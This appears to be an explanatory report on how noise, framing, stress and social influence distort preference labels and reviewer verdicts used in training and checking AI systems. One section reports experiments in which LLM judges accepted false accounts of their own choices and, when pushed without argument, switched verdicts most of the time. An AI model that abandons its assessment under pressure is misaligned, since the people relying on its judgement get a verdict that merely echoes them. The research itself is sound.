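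The experiment shows that an explanation written after a choice is poor evidence of the reasons for it. It also suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar responses are weak. But it doesn't show that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong or unstable. Participants made their choices before the swap, while both responses were on the screen, and an ordinary labelling project would record those choices unchanged. To learn whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again, as in the three-day experiment described earlier, where 68% of choices stayed the same.

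Wu's participants agreed with the pairs' existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a more direct reason to doubt the labels than the swaps are, although people with stable views can still disagree with each other.

### How many bad labels a reward model tolerates

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the 160,800 labels in a public collection and trained reward models on the altered data. The "reward signal" here is the average margin, which is the score of the response that graders preferred minus the score of the other. For a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%.

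Pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as graders did, hardly changed when few labels were reversed. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. At 50%, the labels contained no information and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to about the level of guessing.

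Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check would miss serious damage. Part of the result may have a less alarming explanation, based on the Bradley–Terry formula. If 90% of graders prefer a response, the formula gives it a lead of 2.2. Reversing 16.3% of the labels at random leaves 77% in its favour and cuts the lead nearly in half, to 1.2, but the better response still ranks first. The margin shrinks partly because noisier labels justify less confidence, and developers who only need to select the best response depend on the order of the scores rather than their size.

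However, when 10% of the training labels were wrong, the smaller reward model ranked about 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. When 30% were wrong, it reversed about 20% of pairs.

The effect of wrong labels depends as much on which ones are wrong as on how many. Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the close calls. The smaller model then reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, twice as many as when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its preference on 23%. Since a frame also reverses close calls, this is the study's best evidence that a systematic influence on graders could do more harm than carelessness. However, reversing every close call is an extreme case, and no one has shown that a real frame does so.

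### AI judges under pressure

Some developers replace human graders with large language models (LLMs), which have their own weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models to compare 200 pairs of responses and explain their choices. A second message either calmly misreported the model's choice or reported it correctly but pushed for the other response, ending with "I think you should reconsider."

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. The models could find their earlier answer in the conversation, so they could correct the report without remembering a preference. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without reasons, four accepted false reports significantly more often. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

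Pressure had a much larger effect. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%, although the message contained no argument for switching. When a judge switches this often, its final verdict mostly repeats the opinion in the message and provides almost no information about the responses.

These rates matter for projects in which a person discusses a verdict with an LLM judge and treats its agreement as independent support. They don't apply to ordinary labels from most automated grading, where nobody argues with the judge. Newer models may comply less.

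### Does inconsistency mean there was no preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They examined two public datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For pairs of requests the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

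The PluriHarms result may include framing effects, but it can't isolate them. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so some of the difference could be ordinary inconsistency. The requests also weren't exact paraphrases. For example, one reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

Less consistent people tended to judge requests more leniently, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. People more consistent than the median rated the requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

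The new verdicts were not necessarily better. A strict person who rates every request between 90 and 100 can never show a gap of 15 points, the researchers' threshold for inconsistency. If most requests received high ratings, filtering would tend to keep such people, whether or not they judged carefully. Removing any group of people would also reverse some close verdicts. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

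To explain the inconsistency, the researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same response. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to people constructing a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. All 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so these shares don't mean that more than half of all labels reflect no preference.

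A person can also have a real preference and still answer inconsistently, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose a grader chooses the response they prefer 80% of the time for every pair. If they judged each pair twice, their answers would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), the same figure as in the three-day experiment. But a grader who was certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would also repeat 68% of their answers. All of the first grader's labels contain some information, while most of the second grader's contain none.

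Researchers could tell these graders apart by showing them each pair many times. Over ten repeats, the first would give the same answer every time for 11% of pairs, and the second for 36%. But people would remember their answers, so researchers also need other evidence, such as whether the inconsistency occurs mostly on trivial content.

A consistent grader isn't necessarily reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently for months while measuring different things, and repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the difference.

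### Could stress change what graders reward?

Graders may also share a source of bias unrelated to the question they are asked. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stressful work or exposure to distressing material could change which responses graders prefer. They suggest graders under strain might favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

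The argument resembles the frame example. Suppose a fraction f of labels come from graders under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more sympathetic response by δ. The share of all labels favouring that response then rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the increase is 3 percentage points. If the labels for a pair would otherwise split evenly, this increase moves the learned score difference from 0 to about 0.12.

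Later training can magnify this. Developers usually penalise the system for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the paper calls the strength of this penalty λ. In the ideal case, a shift of 0.12 in the difference between two responses' scores multiplies the odds of producing one rather than the other by e^(0.12/λ), which more than triples the odds if λ is 0.1.

Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it appears. For groups of n graders whose judgements have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judgements is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 graders provide about as much information as 48 independent graders. This correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't cause the bias, which would remain even if the graders were independent.

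Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested this proposal on graders, and their values for f, δ and ρ are only illustrative. They cite evidence that content moderators and people who label harmful material work under severe strain, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. Their audit would check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, controlling for topic, grading rules and the version of the AI system, and stable preferences would count against the hypothesis.

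The plan also includes tests of finished AI systems, such as checking whether sympathetic language increases mainly in replies about distress. That pattern would be weak evidence that graders were strained, because a developer could have chosen it deliberately. The most direct test would be to check whether a grader's preferences shift as their exposure accumulates, but only developers and their contractors hold the necessary records.

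### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

Developers can try to deal with bias after collecting the labels. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

With a high β, graders nearly always choose the response with the higher score. With β near 0, they choose almost at random, so their labels say little about the scores. Developers usually give every label the same β. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate D, the probability that a bias influenced the choice, and calculate a separate value for each label:

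β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. If θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a label with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice problems designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. Every problem had an unbiased answer, but they created the labels themselves so that three out of four favoured the biased answer. In the larger test, the original language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β it did so 1.8% of the time, and after training with the varying β, 67.6%.

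The method can overcome a biased majority because it weights labels rather than only counting them. When three labels favour one response and one label favours the other, the single label wins if its β is more than three times as large. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the model estimates D. The method raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that this model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types it detected about as well as chance.

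With real graders, this strength could become a weakness. In the frame example, 40% of labels favour the better response, A. If the detector flags every choice of B as suspect, A regains the lead once its labels have more than 1.5 times the weight of B's. But with the β values of 0.95 and 0.05, A would win whenever more than about 5% of graders chose it, even if it were worse, so the detector would in effect decide the verdict. If the developer knew that the frame counted 0.8 against A, it would be better to subtract 0.8 from A's lead inside the formula and let the labels determine the rest.

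Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said they wanted. They reply that the method applies only where decades of psychology have found that people reason badly. That argument is persuasive for probability problems, which have correct answers, but much less so for a choice between a blunt response and a gentle one.

### Building a human bias into the training objective

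*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains an AI system directly on individual responses labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". It needs no pairs of responses and no separate reward model.

The quantity that plays the part of a gain or loss is

r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the system now gives response y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training. The value of a response is then

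v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if the response is desirable

v = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

Training minimises the average of λ_D − v for desirable responses and λ_U − v for undesirable ones. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model also uses. The reference point z measures how far, on average, the system has moved from its original behaviour. β sets how quickly the value levels off, and the two λ weights can make undesirable responses count for more than desirable ones.

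Like the value function in prospect theory, this one has a reference point and flattens with distance from it. At β = 1, the curve is about 14 times as steep at the reference point as it is 4 units away. The function leaves out probability weighting, and includes loss aversion only if the developer sets λ_U higher than λ_D. Its gains and losses are changes in the probability of a piece of text, not in anything a grader experiences.

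Correcting a bias and adopting one rest on different views of what graders want. Horter and colleagues assume the bias keeps labels from reflecting a person's values, and they try to remove its influence. KTO treats the way people value gains and losses as part of what the system should satisfy. If people think the harm of one dangerous answer outweighs the benefit of several good ones, a larger λ_U reflects that view. But if they react that way only because the outcome was described as a loss, building the reaction into training would preserve an effect of the wording.

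KTO also doesn't remove framing effects from its labels. If a frame leads graders to mark a sound response as undesirable, training makes that response less likely. The flat parts of the curve limit the influence of some mislabelled examples, since a response that the system is already very unlikely to produce leads to only a small adjustment. Good results from KTO could come from this resistance to outliers, so they wouldn't prove that prospect theory describes graders correctly.

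### Why choices can't separate biases from values

Correcting for bias requires knowing which part of a choice is bias, and this can't be determined from the choices alone. In the frame example, 40% of graders favoured response A, and each row of the table fits that result equally well.

| A's true lead | Effect of the frame | β | Share favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 1 | 40% |
| −0.4 | none | 1 | 40% |
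| −0.8 | none | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.4 | none | −1 | 40% |

In the first row, graders value A more but the wording misleads them. In the second, they value B more, and in the third, they value B much more but choose carelessly. In the last row, they systematically choose what they value less. That is psychologically absurd, but every row would produce the same labels, so only an assumption about people can rule it out. More labels of the same kind would make the 40% estimate more precise, but would not help identify the correct row.

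Randomly assigning the question wording would help measure its effect. If 60% of graders favour A when asked which response is better and 40% favour A when asked which is worse, the wording must account for a difference of 0.8 in log-odds. But this doesn't show which question better measures what graders value, so A's true lead could be 0.4, −0.4 or something in between.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that graders' preferences depend on what they think the AI system can do. Two people who care equally about safety and speed might disagree about a clip of a self-driving car passing close to a cyclist because one believes the car can hold its line and the other doesn't. An algorithm given only their choices could infer that one of them cares less about safety.

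Developers therefore need evidence beyond the graders' choices. For factual errors, they can use responses whose faults they already know. For tone or style, they could show graders both wordings together and ask for a considered judgement. This would be less conclusive than Tversky and Kahneman's combined gambles, in which one option was better whatever happened. Graders who see both wordings may still disagree about whether an admission of uncertainty makes a response better or worse.

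## What imitating a colleague is, and when it misleads

Many review systems show a reviewer what a colleague has already decided. If the reviewer then gives the same verdict, they may have confirmed the colleague's judgment or merely repeated it, and the value of the agreement depends on which they did.

### Four reasons why two reviewers agree

In the earlier example, the AI summary leaves out the bleeding episode on page nine of a patient's record. Maya approves the summary on Monday, and Tom approves it on Tuesday.

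Tom and Maya may have made the same mistake because they had the same evidence. If page nine is a faint scan that neither could read, Tom made the mistake without imitating Maya. Such overlap is common. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, groups were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent, even when nobody had AI help.

Tom may instead have learned from Maya. He knows she is careful, sees that she passed the summary and concludes that page nine contains nothing important. This is informational influence, which Deutsch and Gerard define in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) as accepting information from someone else as evidence about reality.

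They contrast it with normative influence, which is pressure to meet another person's expectations. Under normative influence, Tom reads page nine and thinks the summary is faulty, but passes it because he doesn't want to contradict Maya.

Finally, both may have followed the same AI. Suppose the hospital gives its reviewers a second AI tool that compares summaries with records, and the tool reports "no omissions". Maya and Tom both believe it, and Tom never sees Maya's verdict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes this as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source.

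Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in Tom's situation.

| Why Tom agreed | What would change his verdict |
|---|---|
| Same evidence | A readable copy of page nine |
| Informational influence | Hiding Maya's verdict, or telling him she skipped page nine |
| Normative influence | Letting him vote secretly, even if he still sees Maya's verdict |
| Same AI | Switching off the tool, or giving him one that makes different mistakes |

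The secret vote is an imperfect test, as Deutsch and Gerard's own experiment shows. They asked 101 students to match the length of a line with one of three others. Each student first learned the answers of three other people, who were unanimously wrong on 24 of the 36 trials. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud made an average of 7.1 errors that agreed with the group. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button still averaged 5.9, although people who judge such lines alone make less than one. Much of the remaining influence was probably informational, but some students hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous.

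Deutsch and Gerard told another set of students behind partitions that they were a team, and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students made an average of 12.5 errors each. Copying a wrong answer reduced their team's chance of winning, yet seven of the 15 said they felt obliged to the others. A sense of belonging can therefore influence people even when nobody can see who gave which answer.

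Students behind partitions made 1.4 errors when they first wrote their answer on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, and 3.9 when they first wrote it on an erasable pad. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the paper sheet felt as if others could see what they had written.

### How a cascade begins

Informational influence can mislead a long line of reviewers even if each of them reasons correctly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens in a cascade, where each person does best to follow the earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests.

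Suppose half of all outputs are sound and half are faulty. Reviewers judge the same output one at a time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Each also has private evidence from reading the output, which is right 70% of the time, independently of what the others find. The two kinds of mistake are equally bad, so each reviewer chooses the more probable verdict and tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

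The first reviewer has only their own evidence and follows it, so everyone can infer what they found. The second reviewer agrees if their evidence points the same way. If it points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second reviewer chooses at random.

Now suppose both have passed the output. The third reviewer can work out how likely this was:

If the output is sound: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595

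If the output is faulty: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195

The odds that the output is sound are therefore about 3.05 to 1. If the third reviewer finds evidence of a fault, the odds are multiplied by 3/7 and fall to 1.31 to 1, which is a 57% chance that the output is sound, so the third reviewer passes it either way. The fourth reviewer knows this, so they learn nothing from the third verdict and face the same choice, as does everyone after them. Two initial rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

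When the output is sound, the first two reviewers start a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases the process starts again, so the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. The calculation for a faulty output is the same.

| Procedure | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Long sequence with visible verdicts | 25% |
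| Majority of three independent reviewers | 22% |
| Majority of nine independent reviewers | 10% |

Independent reviewers do better because their random errors tend to offset one another, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains in a discussion of combining advice. In a cascade, later reviewers copy earlier ones, so their own evidence doesn't affect the verdict. Three people voting separately are more accurate here than a sequence of any length.

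This is also why the tenth approval in a cascade adds no evidence. After two approvals, an outsider should put the chance that the output is sound at 75%. The third to tenth reviewers would have approved it whether it was sound or faulty, so the chance is still 75% after ten approvals. Ten independent approvals would have raised it to 99.98%.

Hiding earlier verdicts would prevent the cascade, but not errors that come from a shared AI tool. Suppose nine reviewers work separately, and each has an even chance of following the same tool or relying on their own evidence. If the tool and each reviewer's own evidence are both right 70% of the time, every reviewer is still right 70% of the time. But the majority is wrong in about 25% of cases, compared with 10% for fully independent reviewers, because when the tool is wrong, the majority usually is too.

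AI help doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, one group judged 15 cases with AI help and then another 15 without it. On the later cases, its score for common errors was 18.4, compared with 31.9 for a control group that had worked without AI. The first group may have learned something from the tool and applied it on its own, but this result is weak evidence about the errors people share while they are using a tool.

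### Which features of real reviews break cascades?

The model assumes that half of all outputs are faulty, which is unrealistic for a good AI system. If 90% are sound, even the first reviewer should pass an output despite 70%-reliable evidence of a fault, because the odds that it is sound would still be almost 4 to 1. Reviewers would then pass every output whatever their evidence showed, so even the first verdict would be uninformative. This doesn't happen if their evidence is much better, or if missing a fault does much more harm than rejecting a sound output.

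Unequal expertise can end a cascade or start one sooner. After two approvals, a third reviewer whose evidence is right more than about 75% of the time should act on it, which may end the cascade. But suppose the first reviewer is right 71% of the time, the others 70%, and everyone knows this. Every later reviewer then defers to the first, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If the slightly better reviewer goes second, that person follows their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. Later reviewers can then infer what both of the first two found, and the error rate falls to about 19%.

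Some courts have long avoided letting the most senior member speak first. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues. The survey also describes a model in which departing from the majority can be a sign of expertise. A lone rejection after several approvals may come from someone who knows more than the others.

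**Visible reasons** are a more dependable remedy if reviewers pass on everything they found. Later reviewers can then combine the evidence, and a long enough line of them will almost certainly reach the right verdict. With a note such as "checked pages one to eight", Tom would also know which page to read. But people often pass on only part of their reasoning. According to the survey, wrong cascades can still last forever if each person sees the earlier verdicts but only the previous person's evidence.

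Scores can reveal more about what reviewers found than a pass-or-reject choice, but adding just one middle option may reveal less. Suppose reviewers choose 0 for faulty, ½ for unsure or 1 for sound, and their penalty is the squared distance from the truth. With 70%-reliable evidence, a definite answer has an expected penalty of 0.30, while "unsure" has a penalty of 0.25. The first reviewer therefore chooses "unsure" whatever they found, which gives the next reviewer no information, so everyone after them does the same. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

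**Later feedback** can break a cascade because the cascade rests on little evidence. Even after 50 approvals, a public report of a fault that is no more reliable than one reviewer's reading is enough to make the next reviewer's own evidence count again. In a 1992 calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a line of 1,000 people whose private evidence was right 75% of the time ended in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public information. An average of one public release of evidence raised this to 86%, and ten releases raised it to 98%.

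Feedback on a single diagnosis may come after the patient has been harmed. Feedback is more useful when many teams approve the same reusable AI tool, but even then it seldom reveals that a rejection was wrong.

People in laboratory versions of this problem often **overvalue their own evidence**. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A rational participant would do so at any odds above 1 to 1. Weizsäcker estimated these odds from the results instead of calculating them from the known quality of the evidence, which may exaggerate the bias. But *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) also found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices better than rational updating did.

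Reviewers with Weizsäcker's 2-to-1 threshold would still form cascades in the example, but more accurate ones. The second reviewer would follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, so two approvals would show that both had found the output sound. A third reviewer with contrary evidence would then face odds of 2.33 to 1 against their own view and follow the others. Such a cascade would be wrong only 15.5% of the time, so the 25% figure depends heavily on the coin toss. Reviewers who never followed the others would prevent cascades, but each would be right only 70% of the time, and someone would have to count their votes to get a more accurate verdict.

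People may also forget that their colleagues copied one another. A reviewer who treats ten approvals as independent will be almost certain that the output is sound, and a new report of a fault will hardly change their mind. This mistake makes a cascade much harder to break than the model predicts.

The effort of checking has a similar effect. In the model, reviewers get their evidence without effort, but reading a long record takes time. If checking takes any effort, the second reviewer in the example has no reason to do it. Contrary evidence would at most lead to a coin toss, so copying the first verdict is just as accurate and takes less work. Everyone else copies it too, so all the verdicts depend on the first reviewer's reading.

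### When following a colleague is the better choice

Even in the cascade example, later reviewers are right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% if they had relied only on their own evidence. The benefit is larger when the colleague knows more. If Maya is right 90% of the time and Tom 70%, and their errors are independent, Tom does better to adopt her verdict when they disagree, because there is then a 79% chance that she is right. But if she passed the output, there is still a 21% chance of a fault, so Tom should reject it if missing a fault does at least four times as much harm as a needless rejection.

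When reviewers give scores, Tom can combine his own with Maya's. *Social Influence among Experts*, a study of scientific peer review by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, uses a standard model in which the best weight for a colleague's score depends on how uncertain each person is, not on whether the colleague's score is higher or lower. If Tom's scores are typically off by 10 points and Maya's by 5, he should give hers a weight of 80%. The combined score would typically be off by about 4.5 points, which is better than either score alone.

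This benefit requires Maya and Tom to have different evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination in this example uses only Maya's score. If Maya has copied her score from someone else, her own skill is no reason to trust it.

Following a colleague improves accuracy when the colleague's verdict rests on their own evidence and that evidence is better than the follower's. Reviewers also need to know who is better informed, and they may not be able to judge this from a job title. An organisation that wants to combine several opinions has to record each reviewer's findings before anyone defers, or it will lose the followers' evidence even when deferring was sensible.

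The other argument for imitation is consistency. Graders may disagree about what "helpful" means, and patients may receive different treatment depending on who reviews their records. Learning a shared standard from colleagues can solve this problem, as long as the standard is sound and reviewers apply it to their own reading of each output. Tom can ask Maya whether the hospital requires summaries to mention old bleeding episodes, but he still has to read page nine to find out whether this patient had one.

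## Evidence on reviewers who see other people's verdicts

The most direct studies of reviewers copying each other's verdicts involve people who review human work, such as grant proposals, conference papers and website comments. These experiments show how people respond to one another's judgements, but not how they would check an AI system's output. Experiments with AI advice are closer to that job, but most of them used crowd-workers, who do short online tasks for small payments.

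### Invented scores from other experts

*Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, a working draft by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 277 faculty and research staff at American medical schools reviewed 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. The proposals were competing for prizes. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, which were either all higher or all lower than the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then change their scores. A control group could also change their scores, but saw only their own scores again.

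Reviewers changed their score in 47% of the 393 reviews where they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. With such a small control group, the true rate of spontaneous changes could be as high as about 10%, but the gap is far too large to be chance. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores.

The reviewers worked online and never met the supposed colleagues, so a wish to please them is an unlikely explanation, and informational influence fits better. Some reviewers may also have thought that the organisers wanted them to revise their scores, since the screen showed the other scores beside their own.

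Nearly all changes were by a single point, whether the invented scores were close to the reviewer's own or far from it. The middle of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score, and reviewers moved about half a point on average (counting those who didn't move), or roughly a fifth of the distance. In the standard model of combining scores, the score of one equally reliable colleague with independent evidence should get half the weight. By that measure, the reviewers gave too little weight to scores they believed were real. But the scores contained no information about the proposals, so the changes only added noise. Teplitskiy and colleagues had no separate measure of the proposals' quality and don't claim that reviewers changed their scores too much or too little.

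Women changed their scores 12 percentage points more often than men, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 23 points. Reviewers with a high h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has published, changed theirs less often, but this association fell just short of significance after controlling for other differences between reviewers. Men and women reported similar confidence, spent similar time on each review and started about equally far from the average score, so the researchers found no sign that women had more reason to doubt their first verdict. They suggest that people use gender and status as cues when comparing their own judgement with other people's, but they didn't measure what reviewers thought of the other reviewers.

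When reviewers see each other's scores, and some change theirs more readily than others, the new group average gives more weight to those who change less. Suppose one reviewer gives a 3 and never changes it, while another gives a 7 and lowers it by one point half the time. The group score falls from 5 to 4.75 on average, although neither reviewer has learned anything about the proposal.

Reviewers changed their scores about as often when the supposed colleagues shared their expertise (48% of the time) as when they didn't (46%). A reviewer who wanted independent evidence should have given more weight to colleagues from other fields, because people with the same training are more likely to make the same mistakes.

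Reviewers who had given a proposal a 1 or 2 rarely changed their minds. They may have found a flaw that other people's scores couldn't outweigh. If reviewers of AI outputs behave similarly, a colleague's approval would sway someone with a vague doubt more than someone who has found a definite error. But the researchers didn't ask reviewers for their reasons, and people who give very low scores may just be more stubborn.

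### One early vote on a website

A single vote can also influence people who have no formal duty to review. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing website an artificial positive or negative vote. The positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely (a relative increase, for example from 10% of readers to about 13%) and raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. After a negative vote, other users tended to correct the rating.

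The website's users were not responsible for getting ratings right, and many may have enjoyed supporting a popular comment. A first approval may therefore not always spread more easily than a first rejection. Among the medical reviewers whose initial scores were between 3 and 6, the effects of higher and lower invented scores did not differ significantly.

### Who speaks first in a discussion

Reviewers at scientific conferences often discuss a paper after writing separate reviews. If the first speaker had disproportionate influence, whoever ran the discussion could affect the result by choosing who began.

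Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 papers submitted to ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They chose borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 of these, selected at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to join later. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers to take part in either case, which kept the participants similar across the two groups.

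The requests strongly affected the order. The most positive reviewer opened the discussion of 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. On a six-point scale, the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% of the others, whereas herding towards the opener's view would have led to more acceptances in the first group. The difference could easily be chance (p = .122). The 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances with a positive opener to 1 point more, so a large effect in the expected direction is very unlikely. Some reviewers ignored the requests, so the order itself could matter two or three times as much as the requests did, but that would still be only a few points.

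Earlier studies had found that the first proposal in a group discussion predicted the group's decision. In two of them, people chose whether to speak first. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that those who did may be more assertive in general, and might have dominated the discussion even if they had spoken last. The ICML reviewers had also written down their opinions before the discussion, which may have made them harder to sway.

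### Why scores can influence reviewers when speaking order doesn't

These results are compatible because the two experiments varied different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues varied whether reviewers saw other people's scores. The ICML trial varied who spoke first, but reviewers in both groups could read one another's reviews. Any influence from reading those reviews would have been present in both groups, so it would not have produced a difference between them.

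Scores at ICML moved closer together. The typical spread among one paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score rose by only 0.01. Openers lowered their scores by 0.10 on average in the first group and raised them by 0.20 in the second, but the other reviewers' changes offset this. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 2, 4 and 6, then change these to 3, 4 and 5 after talking. The average is still 4, so a decision based on it stays the same, but the reviewers now seem to agree more. In the medical experiment, all the invented scores were on one side of the reviewer's own, so nothing balanced the shift.

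Imitation may explain the narrower spread at ICML, but reviewers also read the authors' replies and exchanged arguments, which may have corrected mistakes. The trial had no group of papers without a discussion, so it can't separate these causes.

A study of medical audits suggests that some agreement reached through discussion is misleading. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, Hofer and colleagues (2000) had pairs of reviewers discuss the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If it had helped reviewers find the right answer, separate pairs should also have moved closer together. An organisation that counts two verdicts given after a discussion as independent evidence would therefore overestimate how much it knows.

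### A stranger's opinion beside the AI's advice

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether another person's opinion helps people use AI advice. In Experiment 1, 428 crowd-workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the reviews. Three of the four groups also saw the answer of another worker, who had read the review earlier without AI help. This peer agreed with the AI 77% of the time in one group, 50% in another and 30% in the third.

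Peers' opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups. They also increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The table shows the chance that a typical participant followed the AI's answer on a typical film review, calculated from the study's regression results.

| What the participant saw besides the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 79% |
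| A peer from the 77% group, agreeing with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| A peer from the 77% group, disagreeing | 67% | 55% |
| A peer from the 30% group, agreeing with the AI | 83% | 66% |
| A peer from the 30% group, disagreeing | 73% | 49% |

Participants were much less willing to follow the AI when a peer disagreed with it, even when the AI was right, but a peer's agreement never made them more willing. It's unclear why, but seeing a peer contradict the AI elsewhere may have made participants more sceptical of it in general.

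The peers who agreed with the AI only 30% of the time were poor advisers. They contradicted it on 14 of the 20 film reviews, but the AI was wrong about only five, so at least nine of their objections were mistaken. Based on the percentages in the table, a participant would gain at most about 1.5 correct answers on those 14 reviews where the AI was wrong and lose at least about 1.3 where it was right. This helps explain why accuracy stayed much the same. A second opinion from a more accurate colleague could help more.

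Most participants can't have read the film reviews properly. Each was 280 to 300 words long, yet the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. Someone who hasn't read the text has little evidence except the two answers on the screen. The results are therefore better evidence of how hurried people combine other opinions than of how a careful reviewer weighs a colleague's view against their own. The main statistical tests also treated all of a participant's answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The regression behind the table did allow for differences between people and between film reviews.

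In Experiment 2, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues attributed the same second opinions to either another worker or a second AI. The attribution made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's answer. There was no sign that participants followed a peer because the peer was human, but an anonymous worker is a weak test of whether people would follow a colleague.

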